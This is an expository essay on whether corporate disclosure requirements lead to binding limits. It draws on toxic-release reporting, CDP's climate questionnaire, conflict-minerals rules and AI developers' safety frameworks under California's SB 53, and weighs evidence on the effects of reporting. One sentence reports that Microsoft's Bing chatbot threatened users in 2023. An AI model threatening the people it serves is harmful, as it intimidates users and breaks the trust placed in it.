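# Disclosure as a first step towards binding limits on companies

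## What asking for disclosure first means

Governments and campaigners who want companies to behave differently can ask for limits on what companies do or ask companies to disclose what they do. Disclosure is usually easier to win, so many campaigns ask for it first and hope to use what they learn to win a limit later. Laws and campaigns of this kind have covered factory pollution, carbon emissions, minerals from war zones and, more recently, the most capable AI systems.

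A disclosure demand is a campaign's or law's demand that a company publish information about its conduct. It does not require the conduct to change. A performance change is a change in the actual harm or risk, which may differ from the change in the reported figure. A constraint, or binding limit, is a rule or commitment that forbids or requires some conduct and carries a consequence for breaking it.

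California restaurants must post their health-inspection grades at the front door, an example that the business scholars Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell give in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*. This duty is a disclosure demand, which by itself lets a restaurant with a C keep cooking as before as long as it posts the grade. If the owner replaces a failing fridge and fewer diners fall ill, that is a performance change. A rule that lets an inspector shut a kitchen with rats in it is a constraint. If the grade rises from C to B only because a different inspector is more lenient, the reported figure has improved without any change in the food.

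A disclosure-first sequence is a plan to win disclosure now and use it to win a constraint later. People who favour disclosure make two separate claims. The first is that disclosure changes performance, because customers, neighbours or investors read the figures and put pressure on the company, or because managers act on numbers they had never collected before. The second is that disclosure leads to constraint, because legislators can use the figures to see how large a harm is and to write a rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes its toxic-release inventory in both ways. In *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, it calls public information "a strong incentive" for companies to improve and lists technical analysis for regulation among the uses of the data.

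Either claim can be true while the other is false. Posted grades might frighten owners into cleaning up, after which the city council sees no need for a power to close kitchens. Or diners might ignore the grades and the kitchens stay dirty, until a local reporter counts the C grades and an embarrassed council passes a closure rule. A study that finds less pollution after a reporting law is therefore evidence only about performance, and leaves open whether the law brought a limit any closer.

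### Why campaigners start with disclosure

Some campaigners ask for disclosure because they can't get what they first wanted. CDP, a British non-profit that began in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, is an example. Janzwood (2017), in *Carbon Disclosure and Decarbonization*, drew on interviews with its leaders and found that their original plan had "nothing to do with disclosure". They wanted investors to press companies to cut their greenhouse-gas emissions, but soon judged this politically unfeasible and had investors ask for emissions figures instead.

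A company can meet a demand for disclosure with staff time and a document, without closing a production line or withdrawing a product. Toffel and Dowell add that disclosure keeps enforcement costs low for the government and leaves companies free to choose how they respond. Disclosing still takes some effort. CDP's questionnaire had grown to more than 100 questions by 2017, and Janzwood notes that in the early years many companies had no sustainability staff to fill it in.

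Disclosure is also easy to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report, whereas finding out whether a factory has cut its emissions takes measurement and access. Checking that the report is accurate is much harder. The quantities that US factories report to the toxics inventory are usually annual estimates, according to EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025), and facilities may base them on engineering judgement where they have no suitable measurements.

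Finally, disclosure is hard to oppose in public. A company can oppose a limit by talking about jobs and prices, but to oppose disclosure it has to argue that people living next to a plant should not know what comes out of it. This advantage is weaker in court and with regulators. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, adopted climate disclosure rules. States and private litigants sued, the SEC voted to stop defending the rules a year later, and in May 2026 it proposed to rescind them in full, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026).

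### Three reporting schemes

The oldest of the three schemes with a long record is the US Toxics Release Inventory. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people in one night. A serious release at a similar plant in West Virginia followed in 1985. By then public-interest groups were pressing for figures on chemicals released "beyond the fence line", according to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*, and in 1986 Congress created the inventory by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. A facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and in a year manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. Much lower thresholds apply to some especially hazardous substances.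 The list now holds 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, and more than 20,000 facilities report each year what they release to air, water and land and how they manage the rest of their chemical waste. EPA can fine a facility for failing to report, but the inventory is still a disclosure demand because it does not require anyone to release less.

CDP's scheme is voluntary. In 2002, 35 institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, signed its first request for data, which went to 500 of the world's largest companies. The questionnaire asks companies to measure and disclose their emissions, identify the risks and opportunities climate change brings them, and describe how they manage both. It now also covers water, forests, biodiversity and plastics. More than 22,100 businesses answered in 2025, according to CDP's *Keeping Pace* (2026), and 640 investors with US$127 trillion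 in assets backed the request. More than 270 large buyers also asked some 45,000 of their suppliers to take part, and although answering is voluntary, a supplier may find it awkward to refuse a customer. In June 2026 CDP (2026) announced a split backed by the investment firm Permira, and in December Holder (2026), in *CDP formally splits into separate charitable and commercial entities*, reported that CDP had become a for-profit company and had handed its charitable work to a new CDP Foundation.

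Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write a reporting rule for tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo profit from mining these "conflict minerals", and Congress hoped that disclosure would reduce that income. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, sets out the steps. A company that files reports with the SEC must work out whether its products need any of the four minerals. If they do, it must make a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin. If it then has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries, and might not be scrap or recycled, it must trace their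 source and chain of custody and file a fuller report. None of these steps requires the company to stop buying the minerals. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but held that making companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their right to free speech. SEC staff said in April 2017 that they would not recommend enforcing the tracing requirement. According to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), companies still file every year, and the tracing requirement remains largely unenforced.

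### What AI developers publish

AI companies publish two main kinds of document about the dangers of their most advanced models. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These capabilities include giving expert-level help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement. A system card is the developer's report on a particular model's capabilities, risks, safeguards and tests, many of which the developer runs itself.

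California's SB 53, a 2025 law, now requires both kinds of document, and its requirements are a useful guide to their contents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a framework must describe how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, who in the company is responsible for this, how it handles cybersecurity and how its practice aligns with national and international standards. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally. The report published before a model's release, which overlaps heavily with a system card, must give the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise the risk assessments and their results, and describe the role of any outside evaluators. Developers may black out passages of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

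A framework may contain a promise, such as not to release a model that passes some danger threshold. Whether that promise counts as a constraint depends on what happens if the developer breaks it. If the developer can rewrite it at will and without penalty, the promise only discloses what the developer currently intends. AI documents also lack the common units of the older schemes. A factory reports pounds of a named chemical, and a company answering CDP reports quantities of greenhouse gas. Two system cards may describe different tests with different scores, so a reader cannot simply add them up or plot them over time.

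### Why the evidence is hard to read

Three things make it hard to tell whether disclosure changes performance by comparing the harm before and after companies start to report.

Companies that volunteer to disclose differ from companies that do not, a problem researchers call self-selection. When CDP sent out its first questionnaire in 2002, 44 percent of the companies completed it. A firm that answers may already have a department working on emissions, or may be making cuts that it wants investors to notice. If such firms later emit less than the firms that did not answer, the questionnaire may not be the reason. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem because companies cannot decline.

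Reported figures can also change when companies' conduct does not. Such a change is a reporting artefact, caused by what is counted or who must report. In the toxics inventory, a plant that processes 26,000 pounds of a listed chemical one year and 24,000 the next can drop below the reporting threshold and disappear from the data, although its releases have hardly changed. Changes in the rules have a larger effect. EPA's *Making Year-to-Year Comparisons of TRI Data* lists a batch of new chemicals in 1995, seven new industries in 1998 (metal mining and electric utilities among them) and lower thresholds for certain long-lasting toxic substances in 2000. Each change could raise the national total even if no factory released more. To keep comparisons consistent, EPA excludes from a trend starting in 1988 every chemical and industry added later. Even a consistent total of pounds is an imperfect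 measure of harm, since a small amount of one chemical can be more dangerous than a large amount of another.

Other rules can also account for changes that follow a disclosure law. Many of the releases that factories report to the inventory also fall under older limits, such as permits under the Clean Water Act, so a permit may have caused a drop in releases to a river. The effects are especially hard to separate in Congo. The Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010, and two months later the Congolese president announced a ban on mining in three eastern provinces that lasted until March 2011. Any comparison of the region before and after the American law therefore also includes the effects of the ban.

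The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change over the same period in a similar group that is not. Here is an invented example with two towns, of which only Ashby makes restaurants post their hygiene grades:

| Food-poisoning cases a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby (grades posted) | 100 | 70 | −30 |
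| Brook (no grades) | 90 | 80 | −10 |

Cases fell by 30 in Ashby after the grades were introduced, but they also fell by 10 in Brook, perhaps because refrigeration improved everywhere. A simple before-and-after comparison would count all 30 as the effect of the grades. The estimate is instead the difference between the two changes: (70 − 100) − (80 − 90) = −20, or 20 fewer cases. Ashby's higher starting number doesn't matter because the method compares changes, not levels.

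All of this assumes that without the grades, Ashby's cases would also have fallen by 10. Self-selection can make that assumption false. If Ashby adopted the grades because its restaurants were already improving quickly, and cases there would have fallen by 25 anyway, the true effect is 5. A second rule that applies only in Ashby can also make it false, and GAO's statistical analysis of section 1502 shows how hard that problem is to avoid. The analysis compared Congolese territories that the rule was likely to affect most with territories it was likely to affect less, and used July 2010 as the dividing line because companies and governments began to act before the reporting rule existed. But GAO followed earlier studies in counting the territories under the mining ban among the most affected. The ban and the American law therefore affected much the same places at nearly the same time, and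 the comparison cannot cleanly separate their effects. The ban lasted only about six months, though, and GAO's data run to the end of 2022, so the ban is a less likely explanation for changes many years later.

The method also needs a figure from before the reporting scheme began, which a new scheme often cannot supply because companies start counting when it starts. GAO instead used an independent organisation's records of violent events, which went back to 2004. Without such records, the first year of reports becomes the baseline, and it already includes any changes companies made because they expected publication.

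## Three views of what disclosure leads to

Some people who study disclosure expect it to lead to binding limits, because reporting gives governments the measurements, staff and evidence they need to write them. Others think companies accept disclosure to avoid binding limits, and that this makes limits less likely. A third group thinks a well-designed disclosure rule can by itself change what companies do, so governments may not need limits.

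### Disclosure builds towards limits

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to help the state decide how to govern the most capable AI models. In the study that followed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues treated transparency as "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal for policy". They did not argue for or against any particular bill, but they expected published safety practices to help a government work out whether it needs further rules to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and to help regulators decide where to use limited enforcement resources.

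Reporting can prepare for a limit by supplying a unit in which to set it. To cap carbon emissions, a government has to know how many tonnes each plant emits. Toffel and Dowell note in The Regulatory Review that EPA's greenhouse-gas reporting programme began partly as preparation for possible cap-and-trade legislation, under which a government limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits within that limit. AI documents still lack a comparable unit of measurement, but a duty to report test results gives developers and regulators a reason to work one out.

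Reporting also gives people practice. Officials who read many risk assessments learn what a careful one looks like, and outside auditors develop methods and find clients. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a similar case for California's SB 53. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and publish the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report argues that this evidence should inform later policy and that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in how the United States governs advanced AI. It adds that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

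Published promises can also become legally binding. Before SB 53, oversight of advanced AI relied largely on voluntary commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as turning those commitments into duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Such a law is easier to write when companies have already published what they consider good practice, because they would find it hard to argue that their own promises are unworkable.

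Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that uncertainty about AI, often given as a reason to wait, is a reason to demand documents sooner. They separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. If nobody knows how dangerous an ingredient is, that may be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but not to avoid finding out what is in the food.

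Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures for AI. Nine require developers to document something, such as their risk assessments, security measures or procedures for shutting a system down. Two more are meant to stop developers from filling in the documents carelessly. The public would see redacted versions, the authorities would see the full ones, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. A company whose safety testing looked less thorough than its competitors' would then be in a weak position if someone sued it. Casper and colleagues surveyed Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US in February 2025 and found that none gave courts the power to make this comparison.

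A legal duty to document dangers takes away a company's option of staying silent. Without that duty, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may turn up in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal decision, as an example of a company losing a case after it had discussed risks internally.

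Some people in industry object that disclosure could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues agree that it could, but they would welcome that outcome. They argue that if it happened, it would be because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes.

They may still disagree about how much evidence is enough. Casper and colleagues were replying in part to a 2024 article that Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, wrote with 16 others. Bommasani and his co-authors asked that risks meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. If the standard is very high, a government could collect reports for years without meeting it.

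Climate researchers have a more general theory, called sequencing, of how a mild policy can lead to a stricter one. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues begin with the barriers that stop governments from adopting a strict policy at once. The policy may cost too much. The companies that would pay may be better organised than the people who would benefit. Agencies may lack the skills or powers to run the policy, or other countries may undercut it by doing nothing. A policy sequence "ratchets up" when an early measure lowers one of these barriers, making a stricter measure possible. The group published its model in a journal the following year, as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018).

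Germany's support for solar power is one of their examples. In 2000 solar electricity needed a subsidy of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Germany guaranteed renewable producers a fixed price, which gave manufacturers a protected market in which to learn and cut costs. The guarantee also created companies and investors with money at stake in the policy. Germany later raised its 2020 target for renewables from 20 to 30 percent of electricity, and then set a target of at least 80 percent by 2050.

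Such sequences seem to be common. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policies leading towards carbon pricing. This pattern shows the order in which governments acted, but not that the early policies made the later ones possible. Pahle and colleagues set a harder test, which requires a researcher to identify the barrier, explain how the earlier policy helped to overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very difficult in practice.

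Disclosure is also a weaker first step than a solar subsidy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that the first climate policies should generally build interest groups that will support later ones. A subsidy does this by paying people. A reporting rule creates work for auditors, consultants and model testers, but they earn their fees whether or not a limit follows. So disclosure probably does more to help an inexperienced agency than to overcome well-organised opponents. Pahle and colleagues also warn that an early policy can divert governments from the policy they need or lock them into a poor one.

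### Disclosure takes the place of limits

A company that expects regulation will prefer the kind that requires the least change, and may lobby for it. Bommasani and colleagues examine the example of tobacco. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. The first regulation of the industry, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this line. They fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets. Weaker federal rules overrode the states' efforts to go further.

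The cigarette warning gave smokers a conclusion, while the companies kept their own research, which had confirmed the harm, in their files. It was therefore not quite a disclosure demand in the sense used here, and Bommasani and colleagues take the episode as an argument for fuller disclosure with independent checks. But the industry also used the warning, a mild rule, to hold off a stronger one, and companies might use fuller disclosure just as effectively for that purpose.

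The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that legislators like disclosure for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. When something goes wrong, legislators want to act, and a disclosure rule passes easily because it is cheap and meets little opposition. The people it is supposed to help don't read the disclosures or can't use them. When the rule fails, legislators tend to conclude that people need more or better disclosure. By one count reported in The American Prospect, the US federal government alone adopted 133 disclosure policies between 1996 and 2005.

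Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about individuals facing unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowers with loan documents and patients with consent forms. Their argument applies less directly to reports that regulators, investors or journalists read as part of their work, but their account of why legislators choose disclosure applies to both kinds of disclosure.

A disclosure law may also use up political attention. Passing any law takes legislators' time, and once they have passed one, they and the press can treat the matter as dealt with. Bommasani and colleagues warn that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely" to argue for acting soon. But a campaigner who wants a limit could also worry about using the window to pass a reporting law, since it may have closed by the time the reports show that the limit is necessary.

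Their own history of the internet suggests that evidence doesn't always bring action. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The press covered the incident widely and the student was convicted, but policymakers did not reform the network's security. The weaknesses were still there when the internet became commercial.

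The last part of the argument draws on sociologists' observation that organisations can adopt the structures outsiders expect of them while leaving their daily work much as it was. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this separation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to civil rights law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). She argued that the law left employers unsure what compliance meant, and that many responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and procedures, which signalled compliance whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted.

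Companies can respond to reporting rules in the same way. A company can hire a team that learns what readers want to see and produces better reports every year, without necessarily changing how its engineers work. Where disclosure is voluntary, the company can also choose what to report. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused it.

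Some critics see SB 53 as a concession of this kind. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law, with provisions on safety and liability traded away. Brookings takes a friendlier view but notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Anthropic endorsed the final version and said that it largely matched the company's existing practice. OpenAI and Google did not oppose it but stressed that they wanted federal rules to override state rules.

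Supporters can argue from the same facts that a law holding every company to what the better ones already promise brings the others up to that level and stops the better ones from breaking those promises. Industry support alone therefore cannot show whether a disclosure law is a first step towards binding limits or a substitute for them.

A critic who claims that disclosure replaced a limit also has to show that the limit was achievable. If CDP's founders were right that they could not have won emissions cuts, their questionnaire did not replace a limit, at least at the start.

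### Well-designed disclosure can be enough

Some researchers who defend disclosure as a form of regulation in its own right also criticise how governments use it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) called disclosure policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive", and analysed 18 American and international ones to learn why some work anyway.

Their explanation is a model they call the action cycle. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, divide it into six parts, which look like this in the case of restaurant hygiene grades:

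1. The county adopts a grading rule.
2. Restaurants put their grades in the window, which gives the public new information.
3. A diner sees a grade, understands it and cares about it.
4. The diner chooses a restaurant with an A over one with a C.
5. The owner of the C restaurant notices the lost business and works out the reason.
6. The owner cleans up the kitchen.

The cycle can break at any point, and even a completed cycle can do no good. Fung and colleagues call a policy effective only if it significantly advances its own aims. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 partly to reduce heart disease, which depends heavily on how much saturated fat people eat. If shoppers use the labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy but have not been effective in this sense.

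They argue that people use new information only if it fits the way they already make decisions. The information has to be useful to them, reach them in a usable form when and where they choose, and be easy to understand. A grade in a restaurant window meets all these conditions. Figures on toxic releases are much less likely to influence a home buyer, because estate agents don't display them. People also need a real alternative. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact partly because workers had little choice about where to work and little power to change conditions.

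Similar conditions apply to the company. Its managers have to notice that customers are reacting, understand why, care about the consequences, and be able to respond. A car maker whose sales fall after a poor safety rating may need three or four years to design a new model. But companies sometimes act before anyone has seen the information. Food companies brought out healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory, apparently because they guessed how shoppers would react.

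Fung and colleagues' main example of failed disclosure is the reporting of medical errors. State reporting systems did little to improve safety, even though patients had good reason to care about it. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Telling an error apart from an unavoidable bad outcome can take a long investigation. Few people are usually present when an error happens, so it is hard to make hospitals report errors accurately. Patients also tend not to choose hospitals by comparing their safety, because they follow their doctor's advice, arrive in an emergency, or can only use the hospitals their insurance covers.

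Restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. They estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent relative to the rest of California. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not account for all of the improvement, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

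*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, undermined the health finding by re-examining it with more data on illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles began grading, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The same test showed the same apparent effect in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. The original comparison failed because illness in Los Angeles and the rest of the state had not been following similar trends before grading began.

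The remaining evidence is that inspection scores rose and customers changed their behaviour. The higher scores are hard to interpret, because an inspector may hesitate to give a C to an owner who will have to display it. The evidence that customers responded supports the middle of the action cycle, from reading a grade to choosing where to eat. When Fung and colleagues presented Los Angeles as a model, the cycle seemed to have ended with fewer people falling ill, but that is now much less certain.

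Restaurant owners seem to care what customers believe even without grades. According to an article in Choices, Jin and Leslie also looked at inspections from before the grade cards and found that chain restaurants were cleaner on average than independent ones, which they attributed to the chains' reputations. Franchised branches tended to be less clean than branches the chain owned. This fits the idea that businesses keep higher standards when they bear the full harm of a bad reputation than when others share it.

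Voluntary grades appear to work less well. From 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to take part. Bederson, Jin and colleagues, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that restaurants had a grade posted online after only 58 percent of later inspections. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The authors think the best restaurants stayed silent partly to show that they didn't need the grade. Diners therefore couldn't easily tell whether a missing grade meant a dirty kitchen or a very clean one. The case for relying on disclosure is thus mainly a case for compulsory reporting in a standard format.

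Few of these researchers would claim that disclosure is always the best tool. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung observe that governments increasingly turn to it when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. In an article listed by the Ash Center's *Transparency Policy Project*, Elena Fagotto and Fung argue that calorie counts on menus and credit-card disclosures have changed behaviour, while people often ignore privacy policies. They say the difference depends on whether people have real choices and whether the information is simple. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably agree about privacy policies, but they disagree with Fagotto and Fung about how often a disclosure rule can meet these conditions.

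In AI, Martin Casado, a partner at the technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued for a position that could have a similar result. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, he wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. He argues from doubt about the risks and does not claim that published reports will make companies safer. But if lawmakers passed a transparency law and then followed his advice, they would go no further while the evidence stayed inconclusive.

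### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about what happens after a disclosure law:

| | Disclosure builds towards limits | Disclosure takes the place of limits | Disclosure can be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does conduct change? | Perhaps a little at first, and more once a limit exists | Reports improve more than conduct does | Yes, if the action cycle is complete |
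| Who acts on the information? | Legislators, regulators and courts | Hardly anyone outside the company | Customers, investors, neighbours and managers |
| Do limits follow? | Yes, and they draw on the reported data | Rarely, or later than they otherwise would | Not necessarily |
| Does support for limits fall? | No, the evidence strengthens it | Yes, although the harm continues | Perhaps, because the harm has shrunk |
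| Do AI documents meet the conditions? | Yes, if outsiders can check them | No, because companies choose the tests and the wording | Only if readers can compare them and act on the comparison |

Some outcomes can be read as support for more than one view. Suppose that factories cut their pollution by a third after a reporting law, and the legislature then drops a bill that would have required them to cut it by half. Someone who trusts disclosure would count the one-third cut as a success achieved without a limit. A critic would count the further sixth that the bill would have required as a loss caused by starting with disclosure. The two could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether the reporting law was a good idea.

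A limit that follows a reporting law does not prove that disclosure helped bring it about, since a disaster or a change of government might have produced it anyway. Pahle and colleagues' test is useful here. If legislators wrote the limit in the units that companies had been reporting, or relied on staff who had learned the subject from the reports, disclosure probably helped. If they did neither, the limit may have followed the reporting law by coincidence.

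The effect of disclosure in AI depends heavily on who can act on the documents. A business that buys access to a model can read the system card and choose another supplier, but someone at risk from a biological weapon built with a model's help cannot reduce that risk by changing what they buy. Bommasani and colleagues argue that individuals could do a lot to reduce their own risk from cars and cigarettes but cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. Insurers and large customers might apply some of the pressure that diners apply to restaurants. Legislators and courts can use the documents even where customers have no choice, as long as someone can check whether the documents are accurate.

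## Whether public reporting cut toxic pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory owes its reputation to a large fall in the releases that factories report. In May 2000, EPA called the inventory "tremendously successful" in *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting and the 1998 Public Data Release*. Manufacturers, the only industries that had reported from the start, had cut their releases by 45 percent, or 1.54 billion pounds, which implies a fall from about 3.4 billion pounds in 1988 to 1.9 billion in 1998.

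This figure covers only the chemicals that factories had to report in every year. That restriction matters because EPA added 286 chemicals and chemical categories in 1995 alone, according to its *Year-to-Year Comparison of Toxics Release Inventory Data*. *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* put total releases and transfers to other sites at 6.2 billion pounds. Total releases for 1998, including the new chemicals and seven new industries, were 7.31 billion pounds. Comparing those two totals directly would suggest that pollution had risen.

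Releases kept falling for some years, and then the decline slowed. For industries and chemicals in the inventory since 1988, annual releases were 59 percent lower by 2006, according to the Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2006 TRI Data*. Manufacturers' releases fell by only 15 percent between 2014 and 2023, according to EPA. The choice of starting year can also determine whether releases appear to have risen or fallen. On 21 August 2025, EPA published the 2023 figures under the headline *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives*. The same day, Borst (2025) reported for E&E News that chemical pollution had climbed from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023. Both accounts were defensible, because releases were higher than two years earlier but lower than a decade earlier.

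A national total can also fall while many plants get worse. The political scientists Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan studied reports from 1991 to 1997 in a workshop paper published in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). In the average state, releases fell at about 134 facilities and rose at about 100. A few very large plants strongly influence the total. In 1999, 50 of the roughly 21,000 reporting facilities accounted for 31 percent of all releases.

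### How much of the fall is real

Some of the fall may come from plants that slipped below the reporting threshold, which depends on how much of a chemical they use and not on how much they release. In this invented example, two plants clean metal with the same solvent, and each must report if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year:

| Pounds of solvent | Used, year 1 | Released, year 1 | Used, year 2 | Released, year 2 | Reported, year 2 |
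|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 10,200 | 4,000 | 9,900 | 3,900 | Nothing |
| Plant B | 30,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Both | 40,200 | 10,000 | 39,900 | 8,900 | 5,000 |

The reported total falls by half, from 10,000 pounds in the first year, when both plants reported, to 5,000. Actual releases fall by only 1,100 pounds, or 11 percent. Plant A still releases the other 3,900 pounds every year, but they no longer appear in the data.

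The national inventory does not show whether a plant that stops reporting a chemical has stopped using it or just uses a little less. Massachusetts has better records because a 1989 state law requires factories to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The form also asks why they have stopped reporting a chemical, although they need not answer. Lori Snyder used these records in another paper from the EPA workshop to estimate how many releases might have gone unreported. In the worst case, about 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts was an artefact of the threshold. When she sorted facilities into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, missing releases could put a facility in the wrong group up to 45 percent of the time. She returned to the problem, under the name Lori Bennear, in *What do we really know* (2008), a journal article that also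 used the Massachusetts data.

If the worst case applied to the whole country, the official 45 percent fall would shrink to about 27 percent. The true correction is probably smaller, because Snyder's 40 percent is an upper bound and the very large plants that dominate the national total are unlikely to use only just over 10,000 pounds of their main chemicals.

Since 1995, a facility with only a small quantity of a chemical in its waste has also been able to file a short form certifying this without giving the amount. Facilities filed 12,365 of these forms in 2006, 13 percent more than the year before, according to the Center for Effective Government. In *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), GAO warned that changes EPA was making to the reporting rules could reduce the information available to many communities.

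The reports can also be inaccurate. EPA does not require factories to monitor what they emit, so a plant can report a fall just by switching to a more favourable method of estimating its releases. The economist Linda Bui described the data as "riddled with errors" in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005). Some plants had reported total releases smaller than the sum of their releases to air, water and land. EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants at a time.

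In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations that EPA's monitors recorded. They found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the air. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, which holds that in many naturally occurring sets of figures about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. People who guess or invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Reports for two heavily regulated chemicals, lead and nitric acid, did not fit it.

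This is good reason to distrust the exact size of the fall, particularly for those two chemicals, but it does not show by how much to correct the national total. A substantial real reduction still seems likely, because detailed studies of individual industries have found changes in production that fit the reports.

### Other rules that cut the same pollution

Nobody tracked these releases nationally before 1987, so, as Bui notes, it is impossible to test directly whether the inventory caused the fall. She looked instead for explanations within one industry, oil refining. Refineries are few, use well-understood technology and cannot easily replace crude oil with something that is not on EPA's list.

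Between 1988 and 1995 refineries' toxic releases to air fell by about 40 percent, or some 42 million pounds. Their releases to water rose by about 54 percent, but from a much lower level, so the increase was less than 3 million pounds. Refinery output grew by about 9 percent between 1987 and 1995, so lower production does not explain the fall in air releases. Refineries also shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which Bui found were associated with higher toxic releases. Between 1987 and 1992 they used more benzene, toluene, xylene and sulphuric acid but reported releasing less of them. On these figures, refineries had become better at keeping chemicals out of the air.

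Bui found strong evidence that much of this improvement was a by-product of older air-pollution rules. The Clean Air Act limits common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. Refineries' toxic air releases rose and fell with these pollutants, and were lower where refineries spent more on controlling the common pollutants. The strictness of local air rules also affected toxic releases. This makes sense because equipment that stops petrol vapour from escaping also stops the benzene in it. Many of the cuts credited to the inventory might therefore have happened without it.

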